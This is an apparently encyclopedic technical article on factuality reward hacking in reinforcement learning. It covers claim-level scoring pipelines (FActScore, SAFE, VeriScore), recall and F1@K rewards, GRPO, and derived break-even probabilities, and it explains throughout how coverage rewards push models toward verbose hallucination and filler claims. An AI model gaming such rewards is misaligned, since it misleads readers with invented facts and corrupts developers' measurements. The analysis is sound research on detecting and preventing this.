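# Factuality reward hacking in reinforcement learning: recall, precision and verbose hallucination

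## How the factuality of a long answer is turned into a reward

Factuality reward hacking occurs when a language model learns to score well on an automatic measure of factual accuracy without giving readers better answers. It happens in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, a program scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Arithmetic and computer code are simple to score because the result can be compared with a known answer or the code can be tested. A biography or an account of a disease is harder to score because it contains dozens of statements and is seldom entirely right or wrong. Developers therefore score each statement separately and combine the results into one number.

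What the model learns depends on how the reward combines precision and recall. Rewarding precision (making few errors) favours a model that says little, while rewarding recall (covering many facts) favours one that says more, including things it does not know. Most experiments on these two failures date from 2025 and 2026, but the scoring methods they use are a little older.

### From an answer to a list of labelled claims

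In the usual pipeline, a language model first splits the answer into claims, short statements that can be checked one at a time. A search then fetches evidence for each claim from an encyclopedia or the web. A verifier, usually another language model, compares each claim with the evidence and labels the claim supported or unsupported. Finally, a formula computes a score from the number of supported claims, S, and the total number of claims, T.

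*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) gave this pipeline its present form. Its unit is the "atomic fact", a short sentence containing one piece of information, which later work mostly calls a claim. Whole sentences were too coarse because those ChatGPT wrote at the time contained 4.4 atomic facts on average, and about 40% of those sentences mixed supported and unsupported material. The team asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check every atomic fact against English Wikipedia. Because this cost about $4 per answer, the team also built an automatic estimator that retrieves Wikipedia passages and asks a language model whether each claim is true. Its best variants came within two percentage points of the human score for each system.

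Nearly everything built on FActScore shares two of its design decisions. It counts a claim as supported if a chosen source supports it, whether or not the claim is actually true. It also gives every claim the same weight, so a person's date of birth counts as much as what made that person famous.

SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, draws on more evidence than FActScore, which checks claims against a single Wikipedia page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, FActScore rejects the correct claim that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because that fact is on the film's page and not on Flaherty's. It also has trouble with claims such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which no one can check without knowing which film is meant. SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, discards claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question, and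 runs five Google searches for each of the rest. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with annotators who could use the whole web. On 786 claims, FActScore agreed with the annotators 70% of the time and SAFE 84%. SAFE took almost 29 minutes and cost $0.49 per answer when run without parallel processing, compared with 40 seconds and $0.02 for FActScore.

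*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with enough detail to identify it. Song, Kim and Iyyer objected that both earlier methods break down everything in a text, including opinions and figures of speech; their annotators found "I am 1000% better" among the claims that SAFE had extracted for checking. VeriScore processes each sentence together with its neighbours, which makes clear what "he" or "the film" refers to and makes SAFE's rewriting step unnecessary. It also drops the relevance check, because that step was removing good claims. It uses each claim as the search query and gives the verifier up to ten results.

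In Song and colleagues' study, people judged 320 claims against search results and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because contradiction was so rare, VeriScore merges contradicted and inconclusive claims under one label, "unsupported". An unsupported claim is therefore usually one that the search results didn't settle, and it may be true. This is one of several ways a verifier can misjudge an answer.

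VeriScore is still widely used, now with newer models inside it. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, runs it on GPT-5. VeriScore is slow for a training reward, because reinforcement learning has to score every answer the model writes during training, whereas an evaluation scores a few hundred answers once. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, cut the scoring time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds by sending the extraction, search and verification requests in parallel. *VeriFastScore* (2025) also builds on VeriScore to make a faster metric. The rewards discussed here would be too slow for training without such speedups.

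### Precision, detail and the trouble with recall

Precision is S/T, where S is the number of supported claims in an answer and T is the total number of claims. The detail level is S. As Chen and colleagues point out, detail differs from length, because a model can make an answer longer by inventing things, which doesn't increase S.

Precision does not penalize an answer for leaving out facts. Min and colleagues illustrate this with a short biography of Mary I of England in which nearly everything is correct. It says that Mary lost her place in the line of succession and that her half-brother became king, but never explains how she regained her place and came to the throne. Huang and Chen (2024) note in *FactAlign* that a model trained for precision can reach a very high score by giving only the statement it is most confident in.

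The missing quantity is recall. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, a study from Baidu, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) define it using F*(q), the set of all relevant and correct facts that should ideally appear in a high-quality answer to a question q. Recall is the fraction of the facts in F*(q) that the answer states. No one can compute this fraction, because no one has the complete set, and Li and colleagues call defining it infeasible for open-ended text. A schoolchild and a historian would disagree about how many facts belong in a good answer about Mary I, and for most questions nobody has tried to decide. Every recall reward therefore uses a substitute for F*(q), and researchers have used three.

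The commonest stand-in fixes a target number K and asks how near the answer comes to it:

recall@K = min(S/K, 1)

An answer with K or more supported claims has full recall, whatever the claims are about. The SAFE work introduced this measure together with F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and recall@K:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall@K / (precision + recall@K)

with a value of zero if the answer has no supported claim. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two ingredients, so an answer needs both to score well. As long as S is below K, the formula reduces to something easier to think with:

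F1@K = 2S / (T + K)

A true claim raises both the numerator and the denominator of this fraction, while a false claim raises only the denominator. The larger K is, the less each additional false claim lowers the fraction's value.

There is no agreed way to choose K. For each kind of question, Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, which gave 32 for a set of encyclopedic prompts, 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot conversations. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims instead. Huang and Chen, who made early use of F1@K as a training signal, chose K = 100. An answer with 15 supported claims would have full recall at K = 11 but a recall of 0.15 at K = 100. Huang and Chen's printed recall formula also counts all claims, not only supported ones. This may be a notation error, but a reward coded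 that way would give recall credit for false claims too.

Song and colleagues noticed in their results that F1@K favours longer outputs. A model that gives brief, sufficient answers loses recall when other models pad theirs, because the padding raises the median against which recall is measured. They thought it debatable whether the longer answers deserved to be preferred.

The second stand-in replaces the bare number with a checklist of facts. Before reinforcement learning began, Li and colleagues had the model write eight answers to each training question. They extracted the claims from all eight, checked them against a Wikipedia index and kept the supported ones. For their 14-billion-parameter model, removing duplicates and unimportant items cut the list from about 38 supported claims per question to about 11. The checklist reward is the share of these items that a new answer states correctly,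 so an item that the answer omits or contradicts earns nothing. No web search is needed during training, and computing rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds with FActScore. The one-off preparation, which included building the checklists and training the reward models, took about 20 hours.

Unlike a number, a checklist specifies which facts matter. But it includes only facts that the model produced in at least one of its eight attempts, so it omits any fact that all eight missed, however central. Claims that match no item on the list, whether true or invented, do not change the reward.

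The third stand-in is the detail level, S, with no target. Chen and colleagues prefer it because they regard K as a "semi-arbitrary constant" that does not reflect how many facts a question requires. Their objection is fair, but without K every extra true claim raises the score, whereas recall@K stops rising once S reaches K. A developer who uses the raw count as a reward therefore has to restrain it in some other way, for instance by taking its logarithm, as Chen and colleagues do.

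*Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) uses "recall" in a different sense, to mean retrieving one memorised answer to a short question from a model's parameters, with no documents to consult and no written reasoning. It tests whether reinforcement learning improves this kind of recall, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training with this reward raised accuracy by about 27% in relative terms on average, and on one set of questions it took a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from 30% to 46%. The gain came mostly from facts that the model already held but rarely gave as answers, since the untrained model could usually produce them within 256 attempts. Because each question has one right answer, a model cannot raise its score by writing more, as it can when recall means coverage of many claims, the quantity that K and the checklist approximate.

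### From a score to a change in the model

A score becomes a training signal only by comparison with what the model would otherwise have written. Older algorithms train a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict that baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made famous, gets the baseline from the model's own answers. For each prompt the model writes a group of G answers, and the reward function scores them all. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each answer i:

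advantage of i = (reward of i − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely, and it limits how far a single update can move the model. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers. Li and colleagues used 8, and Chen and colleagues used 4 in a variant that subtracts the average but leaves out the division.

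Two features of this procedure matter for factuality. First, the advantage is relative, so an answer full of errors still gains probability if the other answers to the same prompt scored lower. Second, every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage, regardless of which sentences earned the reward. When a long answer gets a positive advantage, its invented claims therefore become more likely along with its true ones. Over many prompts, this is corrected only to the extent that answers with more invented claims get lower rewards, which depends on the reward formula.

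The full GRPO objective also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, normally the model as it was before training. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained model's next-token probabilities have moved from the reference model's, multiplied by a coefficient. A gain in reward therefore has to outweigh the penalty for the drift it causes. The coefficient in *DeepSeekMath* was 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* periodically replaced the reference model with the latest version, so the reference point moved during training. Li and colleagues include the KL term in their printed objective, but their published settings for reinforcement learning put its coefficient at zero. They instead restrained the model with a length penalty and a small reward from a preference model (a model trained to predict which answers people like). When they adapted the method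 to an ordinary chat model, they dropped the preference reward and relied on the KL term. The KL term does not measure whether answers are true, so it slows good and bad departures from the reference model alike.

### When the score and the purpose part company

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe reward hacking as behaviour that maximises a proxy reward while degrading or bypassing the objective the proxy stands for. They trace it to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A stricter definition, which they take from Skalse and colleagues, requires performance on the true objective to fall as the proxy is optimised. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything, since the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well.

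The true objective is an answer that is accurate, sufficiently complete and to the point. In the simple cases, the proxy is a function of S and T, so two answers with the same S and T earn the same reward even if one explains the subject and the other lists trivia.

When a reward favours coverage, reward hacking can take the form of verbose hallucination, a long answer whose added length brings in false claims along with true ones. Longer answers tend to be less precise even without such a reward. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies and changed only the number of words requested. Precision was about 94.5% at 100 words and 90.5% at around 500. For descriptions of things other than people, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. To test whether early mistakes caused later ones, they planted an error in the first sentence, but the precision of later sentences hardly changed. The explanation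 that held up was what they call facts exhaustion, in which the model first states what it knows best and then has to use material it knows less well. Min and colleagues had already found that precision declines from the beginning of an answer to its end. The declines in the GPT-4o experiment are small, but a reward for further claims pushes a model to continue well past 500 words, with precision falling further as it does.

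The reward depends heavily on the formula, as the following example shows. Suppose a model writes three answers to the same question and the verifier makes no mistakes. The short answer has 5 claims, all true. The medium one has 20, of which 15 are true. The long one has 60, of which 25 are true.

| Answer | T | S | False claims | Precision | Recall@20 | F1@20 | Recall@64 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
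| Short | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Middle | 20 | 15 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Long | 60 | 25 | 35 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

Precision alone ranks the short answer first, and the detail level alone ranks the long one first. F1@20 ranks the middle answer first, which is probably what most readers would choose. Raising K to 64 is enough to put the long answer first, despite its 35 false claims. Both values of K are plausible, at least for evaluation. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) scores biographies with K = 20, and Li and colleagues use K = 64 on two of their benchmarks.

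The reversal comes from the 40 claims that the long answer adds to the middle one, of which 10 are true and 30 false. At K = 64, the number of supported claims rises by two thirds, from 15 to 25, while T + K grows by less than half, from 84 to 124, so the score rises. At K = 20, recall reaches its maximum at the twentieth true claim. The last five true claims add nothing to recall, and the 30 false ones lower precision, so the score falls. Adding one more claim raises the expected reward only if the claim's probability of being true exceeds a break-even probability, which is lower when K is larger.

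When GRPO treats the three answers as a group, the F1@64 scores give advantages of about −1.39 for the short answer, +0.49 for the middle one and +0.90 for the long one. Training would push hardest towards the long answer, which is mostly wrong. The F1@20 scores give advantages of −1.25, +1.19 and +0.06. The middle answer now gets nearly all the positive advantage, but the long one still scores just above the group's average, and training makes the short answer less likely even though it is the only one without errors.

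## When one more claim raises the reward

Changing K reversed the ranking of the middle and long answers because K affects how much a false claim costs. The same cost can be calculated for any reward that depends only on S and T. Suppose an answer has S supported claims out of T, and the model could add one more claim that has probability p of being true. For now, suppose also that the verifier makes no mistakes, so that "true" and "supported" mean the same thing. A true claim changes the counts to S + 1 out of T + 1, and a false one changes them to S out of T + 1. Adding the claim raises the expected reward R when

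p × R(S+1, T+1) + (1 − p) × R(S, T+1) > R(S, T)

Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = [R(S, T) − R(S, T+1)] / [R(S+1, T+1) − R(S, T+1)]

The numerator is the reward lost by adding a false claim. The denominator is the reward after adding a true claim minus the reward after adding a false one. The derivations here are original and based on the published reward formulas, except where the text credits a paper with the same result.

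### Counts, precision and fixed penalties

A reward that counts supported claims, R = S, doesn't fall when a claim is false. The break-even probability is therefore zero, and any claim with some chance of being supported raises the expected reward. Recall@K works the same way until S reaches K, after which further claims change nothing. Checklist recall also has a break-even of zero for guesses at items on the list, because a wrong guess scores no lower than leaving the item out. Li and colleagues therefore combine it with two other terms, one for accuracy on the checklist items and one for the truth of claims beyond them. *LongRLVR* (2026) describes the same weakness in a task where a model selects the useful passages of a long document. With recall as the only reward, the best policy would be to select every passage.

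Under precision, R = S/T, adding a false claim lowers the reward by S/[T(T+1)], and adding a true claim gives a reward 1/(T+1) higher than adding a false one. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the break-even probability, p* = S/T, so a new claim raises the expected reward only if it is more likely to be true than the answer's present claims are on average. For the same reason, removing the claim least likely to be true raises expected precision, which also raises the threshold for the remaining claims.

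A developer can instead give one point for each true claim and subtract c points for each false one. An extra claim is then worth p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 0.5 for c = 1, 0.75 for c = 3 and 0.9 for c = 9. It doesn't depend on S or T, so it is the same for the first claim as for the fiftieth, and for a famous person as for an obscure one. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), an evaluation of systems that answer from retrieved documents, scores whole answers this way with c = 4 and derives a threshold of 0.8.

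The strictest rule rewards an answer only when every claim is right. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives an answer a reward of 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. If the existing claims have probability q of all being right, adding an independent claim with probability p of being right changes the expected reward from q to pq, which is lower unless the new claim is certain. Twenty independent claims that are each 95% likely to be true have only a 36% chance of all being true, so this reward strongly favours short answers. The team relies on the KL penalty to preserve the correct material that the model already produced. Because the verifier looks only for contradictions, it doesn't penalize an invented claim that the documents don't address.

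### F1@K pays for unlikely claims

While S is below K, recall@K is S/K and F1@K reduces to 2S/(T + K). A false claim then costs 2S/[(T+K)(T+K+1)], and a true claim is worth 2/(T+K+1) more than a false one. The break-even probability is therefore

p* = S / (T + K) = F1@K / 2

The break-even probability is half of F1@K, so it cannot exceed one half. Take an answer with S = 30 and T = 40, close to the averages of a model that Chen and colleagues at Meta trained for precision alone. Its precision is 0.75, and with K = 64 its F1@K is 0.58 and its break-even probability is 30/104, or 0.29. Here F1@K rewards adding some claims that are more than twice as likely to be false as true, even though it appears to balance accuracy and coverage. Huang and Chen's *FactAlign* used K = 100, which would lower the break-even probability for this answer to 0.21.

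The threshold is even lower when fewer of the answer's claims are true. If only 5 of 20 claims are true and K is 64, another claim raises the expected reward if its probability of being true is above about 0.06. F1@K is therefore most lenient towards guesses on the subjects a model knows least about, where most readers would want it to be strict.

The incentive changes abruptly when S reaches K. Recall then stays at 1, so only precision can change the score. The break-even probability becomes S(S+T+2)/[(S+T)(T+1)], which is very close to S/T. For the answer with 30 true claims out of 40, it is 0.75 for any K of 30 or less. The reward therefore favours guessing if a developer sets K slightly above the number of true claims the model can supply, but is close to precision if K is slightly below that number.

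Some developers weight recall more heavily by using the F-beta score with β above 1. The same steps then give p* = S/(T + β²K). *LongRLVR* suggests β = 2 for choosing passages, where the relevant set is known and a wrong choice adds an irrelevant passage but no false claim. For factual claims, β = 2 would keep p* below 0.2, and at 0.10 in the example with K = 64.

### Precision with a bonus for detail

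Chen and colleagues at Meta combine a slightly altered precision with the logarithm of the number of supported claims:

R = S/(T + 1) + w × log(1 + S)

Here w is the weight on detail, and the logarithm is natural. Their full reward also has a term from a judge model, which depends on more than S and T and is left out of this calculation. A false claim costs S/[(T+1)(T+2)] and leaves the logarithm unchanged. A true claim is worth 1/(T+2) + w × log[(S+2)/(S+1)] more than a false one. Dividing and multiplying through by T + 2 gives

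p* = [S/(T+1)] / [1 + w(T+2) × log((S+2)/(S+1))]

With S = 30 and T = 40, the break-even probability is well above 0.5 at all three weights the team tried: 0.73 at w = 0, 0.72 at w = 0.01 and 0.65 at w = 0.1. A weight of about 0.35 would lower it to 0.5, and a weight of about 1.15 would lower it to its value under F1@64.

The 1 in the denominator prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. Amatya and colleagues observe that S/(T+1) equals precision multiplied by T/(T+1), so the longer of two answers with equal precision gets a higher reward. The advantage is large for very short answers and almost gone by 40 claims. If an answer consists of one true claim, adding a second raises the expected reward when that claim is more than 50% likely to be true, whereas under plain precision even a certainly true claim would not raise it.

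The table applies these results to a model whose first claim is 95% likely to be true, its second 94%, and so on, falling one percentage point with each claim. The model has to make at least one claim and stops when the next one would lower its expected reward.

| Reward | Break-even at S = 30, T = 40 | Claims written | Expected false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if every claim is true, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
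| S/T | 0.75 | 1 | 0.05 |
| S/(T+1) | 0.73 | 13 | 1.4 |
| +1 if true, −4 if false | 0.80 | 15 | 1.8 |
| S/(T+1) + 0.1 × log(1+S) | 0.65 | about 24 | 4 |
| F1@20 | 0.75 | about 25 | 4 |
| +1 if true, −1 if false | 0.50 | 45 | 12 |
| F1@64 | 0.29 | 64 | 23 |
| S | 0 | 95 | 49 |

Real knowledge doesn't decline this neatly, but in this example the same model would write anywhere from 1 to 95 claims depending on the reward. Moving from F1@20 to F1@64 adds about 39 claims, roughly half of them false.

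### The same threshold in classification

The F1/2 result is older than language-model rewards. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, studied programs that decide which items in a collection deserve a label. They proved that a program with accurate probabilities maximises F1 by labelling every item whose probability is at least half the best F1 it can achieve. *An interpretable alternative to the F1 measure* (2023) derives the same threshold in a few lines of calculus. Below the target, the result corresponds exactly to F1@K, with the labelled items as the T claims and the items that truly deserve the label as K. The only difference is that S/(T+K) gives the threshold for an answer at any stage, while Lipton and colleagues give it at the optimum, where adding claims stops raising the score.

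In classification, the data determine the number of positive items, but here the developer chooses the corresponding number, K. With a large K, claims that are less likely to be correct can still raise the reward of any answer.

Lipton and colleagues also pointed out that whether an item gets the label depends on the rest of its batch. An item with a probability of 0.1 gets it if it is the most probable in the batch, but not if the batch is large and the other items have a probability of 0.5, because the threshold is then about one third. The same dependence makes F1@K lenient in weak answers. Lipton and colleagues contrast this with ordinary cost-based decisions, where the threshold depends only on the costs of the two kinds of error, as it does with a fixed penalty c.

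They also show that a program that cannot tell its items apart at all maximises expected F1 by applying the label to every item. They illustrate the danger with medical articles and a vocabulary of 26,853 subject labels. If the program loses the information that predicts a rare label, the best strategy for an F1 score averaged over labels is to apply that label often.

### Confidence targets

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) start with a confidence threshold and derive the penalty from it. They argue that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They propose stating a confidence target t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering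 then has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when the chance of being right is above t. This is the same rule as a fixed penalty of c = t/(1 − t), because c/(1 + c) then equals t. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) With a target of zero, the score is ordinary accuracy, the counterpart of counting supported claims.

The proposal is for evaluation and mostly covers questions with a single answer. For a biography, Kalai and colleagues suggest the all-or-nothing rule, which counts any response with at least one falsehood as an error, though they add that considering degrees of error would be natural. Extending the target to each claim separately is more lenient, because one mistake doesn't cancel the credit for everything else. Leaving a claim out then takes the place of "I don't know".

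A fixed t still commits the developer to one view of how bad errors are. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids this by having the model state a confidence with its answer and averaging the reward over all thresholds. If the thresholds are spread evenly, the reward is the answer's correctness (1 or 0) minus the squared difference between that value and the stated confidence. For any given answer, the model gets the highest average reward by stating the true probability that the answer is correct.

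### From the incentive to verbose hallucination

A low break-even probability gives the model an incentive to add uncertain claims, but this leads to long answers full of made-up claims only if three further premises hold. The model must have uncertain claims to add, it must be able to tell roughly how likely they are to be true, and training must teach it to act on the incentive. Each of these premises is open to objection.

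Models probably have many uncertain claims they could add. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified case, that the error rate on arbitrary facts of a model that has only been pretrained is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model can be expected to invent at least about a fifth of the birthdays it gives. Before any factuality training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that the Meta team started from averaged 22.1 unsupported claims per answer and 23.5 supported ones.

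But a model may also have many claims that are certain and irrelevant. Under every reward in the table except the all-or-nothing rule, even a trivial claim that is 99% likely to be true is worth more than one at 40%. A model could therefore meet a coverage target with filler claims and never invent anything. Under F1@K, this filler would even increase how likely a later guess must be to be true before adding it raises the reward, and it would remove most of the incentive to guess once S reached K. Invention is therefore only one way to exploit such a reward, but it can still help the model score higher. When the reward is a raw count, adding both guesses and filler scores higher than adding filler alone.

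The evidence is mixed on whether models can judge their own claims. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) 4,326 short factual questions and stated how much credit abstaining would earn. The models abstained more as that credit rose, so they could partly identify which answers were doubtful. At the equivalents of penalties 3 and 9, however, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had refused every question.

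Training can improve this ability. *Only Say What You Know* taught models to mark each reasoning step as reliable or unreliable, using labels from VeriScore, and to build the answer from the reliable steps. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average F1@K over five benchmarks rose from 65.6 to 69.1, and to 70.6 after further training under a stronger model. Obscure facts seem to be harder. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer only when their chance of being right exceeded a target stated in the prompt. On competition mathematics, the larger model's average shortfall from the target was zero, compared with 0.22 for a model trained on correctness alone. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, its shortfall was 0.368, compared with 0.372 for the model trained on correctness alone.

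Poor self-knowledge does not protect against verbose hallucination, however. Suppose each claim a model can make has a 30% chance of being true. Below the target, the break-even probability is 0.3 × T/(T + K), which is always less than 0.3, so each extra claim raises the expected reward. With K = 64, the model would make about 213 claims before reaching the target, and about 149 of them would be false. This is the "label everything" result of Lipton and colleagues in another setting. The ability to judge claims determines which ones a model adds, and a model without it may add more. A fixed penalty of c = 1 would make the same model say as little as possible, since its 30% chance of being right is below the break-even probability of 0.5.

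The premise about training is the weakest, because a model in reinforcement learning doesn't calculate break-even probabilities. The algorithm compares whole answers, and one claim changes the reward only slightly. In the example with K = 64, a true claim raises the reward from 0.577 to 0.590 and a false one lowers it to 0.571. Other differences between the answers can easily hide changes that small. The incentive should be easier to learn when answers in a group differ by dozens of claims, as they can when their lengths vary.

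He and colleagues identified a more specific obstacle, GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that of eight answers to a short question, two are wrong and six are abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the wrong answers get an advantage of −1.73 and the abstentions +0.58. A penalty of 9 gives the same advantages, because it also enlarges the standard deviation. The penalty's size affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions together, and such groups were rare. This explains why an earlier attempt to train one model for many confidence targets had failed. He and colleagues then removed the division when training a model with 4 billion parameters. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When they restored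 the division, the model again behaved almost identically at different targets.

Experiments by He and colleagues also show that two rewards with the same break-even probability can train a model differently. A target near 1 requires a very large penalty, which can dominate training and make it unstable. Multiplying all the rewards for a given target by 1 minus that target shrinks the penalty without changing the break-even probability, but a model trained with this scaling from the start failed to distinguish the targets. The version they chose starts with the full penalty and introduces the scaling gradually.

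This obstacle should matter less for long answers. S and T vary between answers, so a group usually contains many different rewards, and dividing them by one number preserves their relative distances. The Meta team's variant omits this division. But in a short or heavily restrained run, the model may never respond to the incentive. When Amatya and colleagues reran the Meta recipe with a tenth of the published training, adjusting only a small set of added weights, the reward stayed flat and the number of supported claims fell slightly.

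## Rewarding recall: longer answers with more true and more false claims

The break-even probabilities imply that a reward for coverage will favour guessing, but a model may respond to that incentive weakly or not at all. Testing this means changing only the weight on recall during training. Li and colleagues at Baidu did so with the Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning Framework (KLCF), published in September 2025 and later revised. They assume that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mostly changes how much of it the model expresses. The reward should therefore lead the model to state more of what it knows without going beyond it.

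### A checklist from the model's own answers

Li and colleagues built the checklist from the base model's own answers so that it would include only facts the model had some chance of stating. They showed the model ten worked examples, then sampled its answers to the training questions. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each claim extracted from these answers with ten passages from a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia and labelled it supported, refuted or lacking enough information. Only supported claims could enter the checklist, which had about 11 items per question for the 14-billion-parameter model.

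During training, a verifier compares each item on the list with the new answer and marks the item consistent, contradictory or missing. Two rewards follow from these counts:

checklist recall = consistent / (consistent + contradictory + missing)

checklist precision = consistent / (consistent + contradictory)

The third reward, truthfulness, is the average estimated probability that each claim in the answer is true. A separate model, the same size as the one in training, estimates these probabilities without search results. The factual reward is a weighted average of the three rewards. In the main experiments, the total reward also included a small reward from a preference model and penalties for the wrong format and excessive length.

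### Inventions outside the list

Checklist precision measures accuracy only for claims that concern an item on the list, so it misses errors in the rest of the answer. If the list gives a lawyer's birthplace and university, a wrong university lowers the score, but an invented prize doesn't change it because no item is about prizes.

Suppose an answer makes 40 claims and is scored against a checklist of 11 items. It states six of the items correctly, contradicts one and omits four. Checklist recall is 6/11, or 0.545, and checklist precision is 6/7, or 0.857. When Li and colleagues used the checklist alone, they gave recall a weight of 1/3 and precision a weight of 2/3, so the reward would be 0.753.

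Suppose the model attempts one of the four missing items. If it gets the item right, recall rises to 7/11, precision rises to 7/8 and the reward rises by 0.042. If it gets the item wrong, recall stays the same, precision falls to 6/8 and the reward falls by 0.071. The break-even probability is 0.071/(0.071 + 0.042), or about 0.63. It would be zero if the reward measured only recall, so the precision term discourages wild guesses about listed facts. But a claim on any other subject leaves the reward at 0.753 whether it is true or false, and the 40 claims already in the answer don't enter the calculation.

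Rewarding recall can encourage unlisted claims even though they earn zero reward, because the model isn't shown the checklist and making more claims raises its chance of including a listed item. Suppose it adds ten claims. One concerns a checklist item the response had missed and is 90% likely to be true, while the other nine are off the list and each 30% likely to be true. The expected reward rises by 0.031, although on average 6.4 of the ten new claims are false.

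The truthfulness reward reverses this result. Li and colleagues eventually chose weights of 1/4 for recall, 1/4 for checklist precision and 1/2 for truthfulness. If the probability estimates are accurate and average 0.8 over the first 40 claims, the ten new claims lower that average to 0.71, which reduces the total reward by 0.044. The expected gain from the checklist is only 0.022, so the total falls by 0.022. A claim off the list now raises the expected reward only if its probability of being true is above 0.8, the average of the existing claims, as with ordinary precision.

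The probability estimates are imperfect. On a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims, the 14-billion-parameter truthfulness model was right 83% of the time. Its training data contained only supported and refuted claims. Of the claims extracted for this model, about 26,000 contradicted Wikipedia and about 115,000 couldn't be settled because Wikipedia had too little information. Li and colleagues left out the unresolved claims. An invented detail about an obscure person is likely to be one of these, since Wikipedia seldom contradicts claims about things it doesn't cover. *Beyond Precision* (2026), a comparison of several models' long answers, also finds that errors come more often from missing support than from direct contradiction. The truthfulness model had no examples of such inventions to learn from, though it may still recognise them.

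Li and colleagues also tried scoring truthfulness only for claims not on the checklist, which seems meant to close the gap. This version did slightly worse on most measures, which they attribute to omissions and errors in the checklists. Another flaw is that the formula gives a truthfulness reward of zero to an answer with no unlisted claims, so adding one raises the expected reward even if the claim is probably false.

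### What happened when the weights changed

The main experiment trained the base version of Qwen2.5-14B with six sets of reward weights. The evaluation prompts came from LongWiki, whose questions come from Wikipedia articles; LongFact, which asks about particular people, places and other objects; and the hard part of Factory, a set of difficult prompts checked by people. Recall here is recall@K, with K = 32 for LongWiki and 64 for the others, so it counts supported claims of any kind, not only checklist items. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's. The rows below are ordered by the weight on truthfulness.

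| Weights: recall, checklist precision, truthfulness | LongWiki recall / precision | LongFact recall / precision | LongFact win rate | Factory recall / precision | Factory win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 0.661 / 0.435 | 0.614 / 0.685 | – | 0.239 / 0.314 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 / 0.424 | 0.729 / 0.672 | 95.0% | 0.243 / 0.266 | 81.5% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.695 / 0.490 | 0.748 / 0.689 | 96.4% | 0.273 / 0.258 | 79.3% |
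| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.692 / 0.512 | 0.781 / 0.706 | 95.4% | 0.281 / 0.323 | 70.3% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 (chosen) | 0.681 / 0.552 | 0.776 / 0.704 | 94.6% | 0.296 / 0.350 | 65.5% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.434 / 0.679 | 0.642 / 0.761 | 49.2% | 0.241 / 0.435 | 22.9% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 / 0.724 | 0.633 / 0.793 | 36.8% | 0.243 / 0.492 | 15.3% |

With the checklist rewards alone, recall rose and precision fell on all three benchmarks, as expected given the incentive. The drop in precision was modest, about one percentage point on LongWiki and LongFact and five on Factory. (The paper's main results list the base model's Factory precision as 0.302, which would make the Factory drop smaller.) On a fourth test, biographies scored with FActScore, precision rose from 46.8% to 48.8%.

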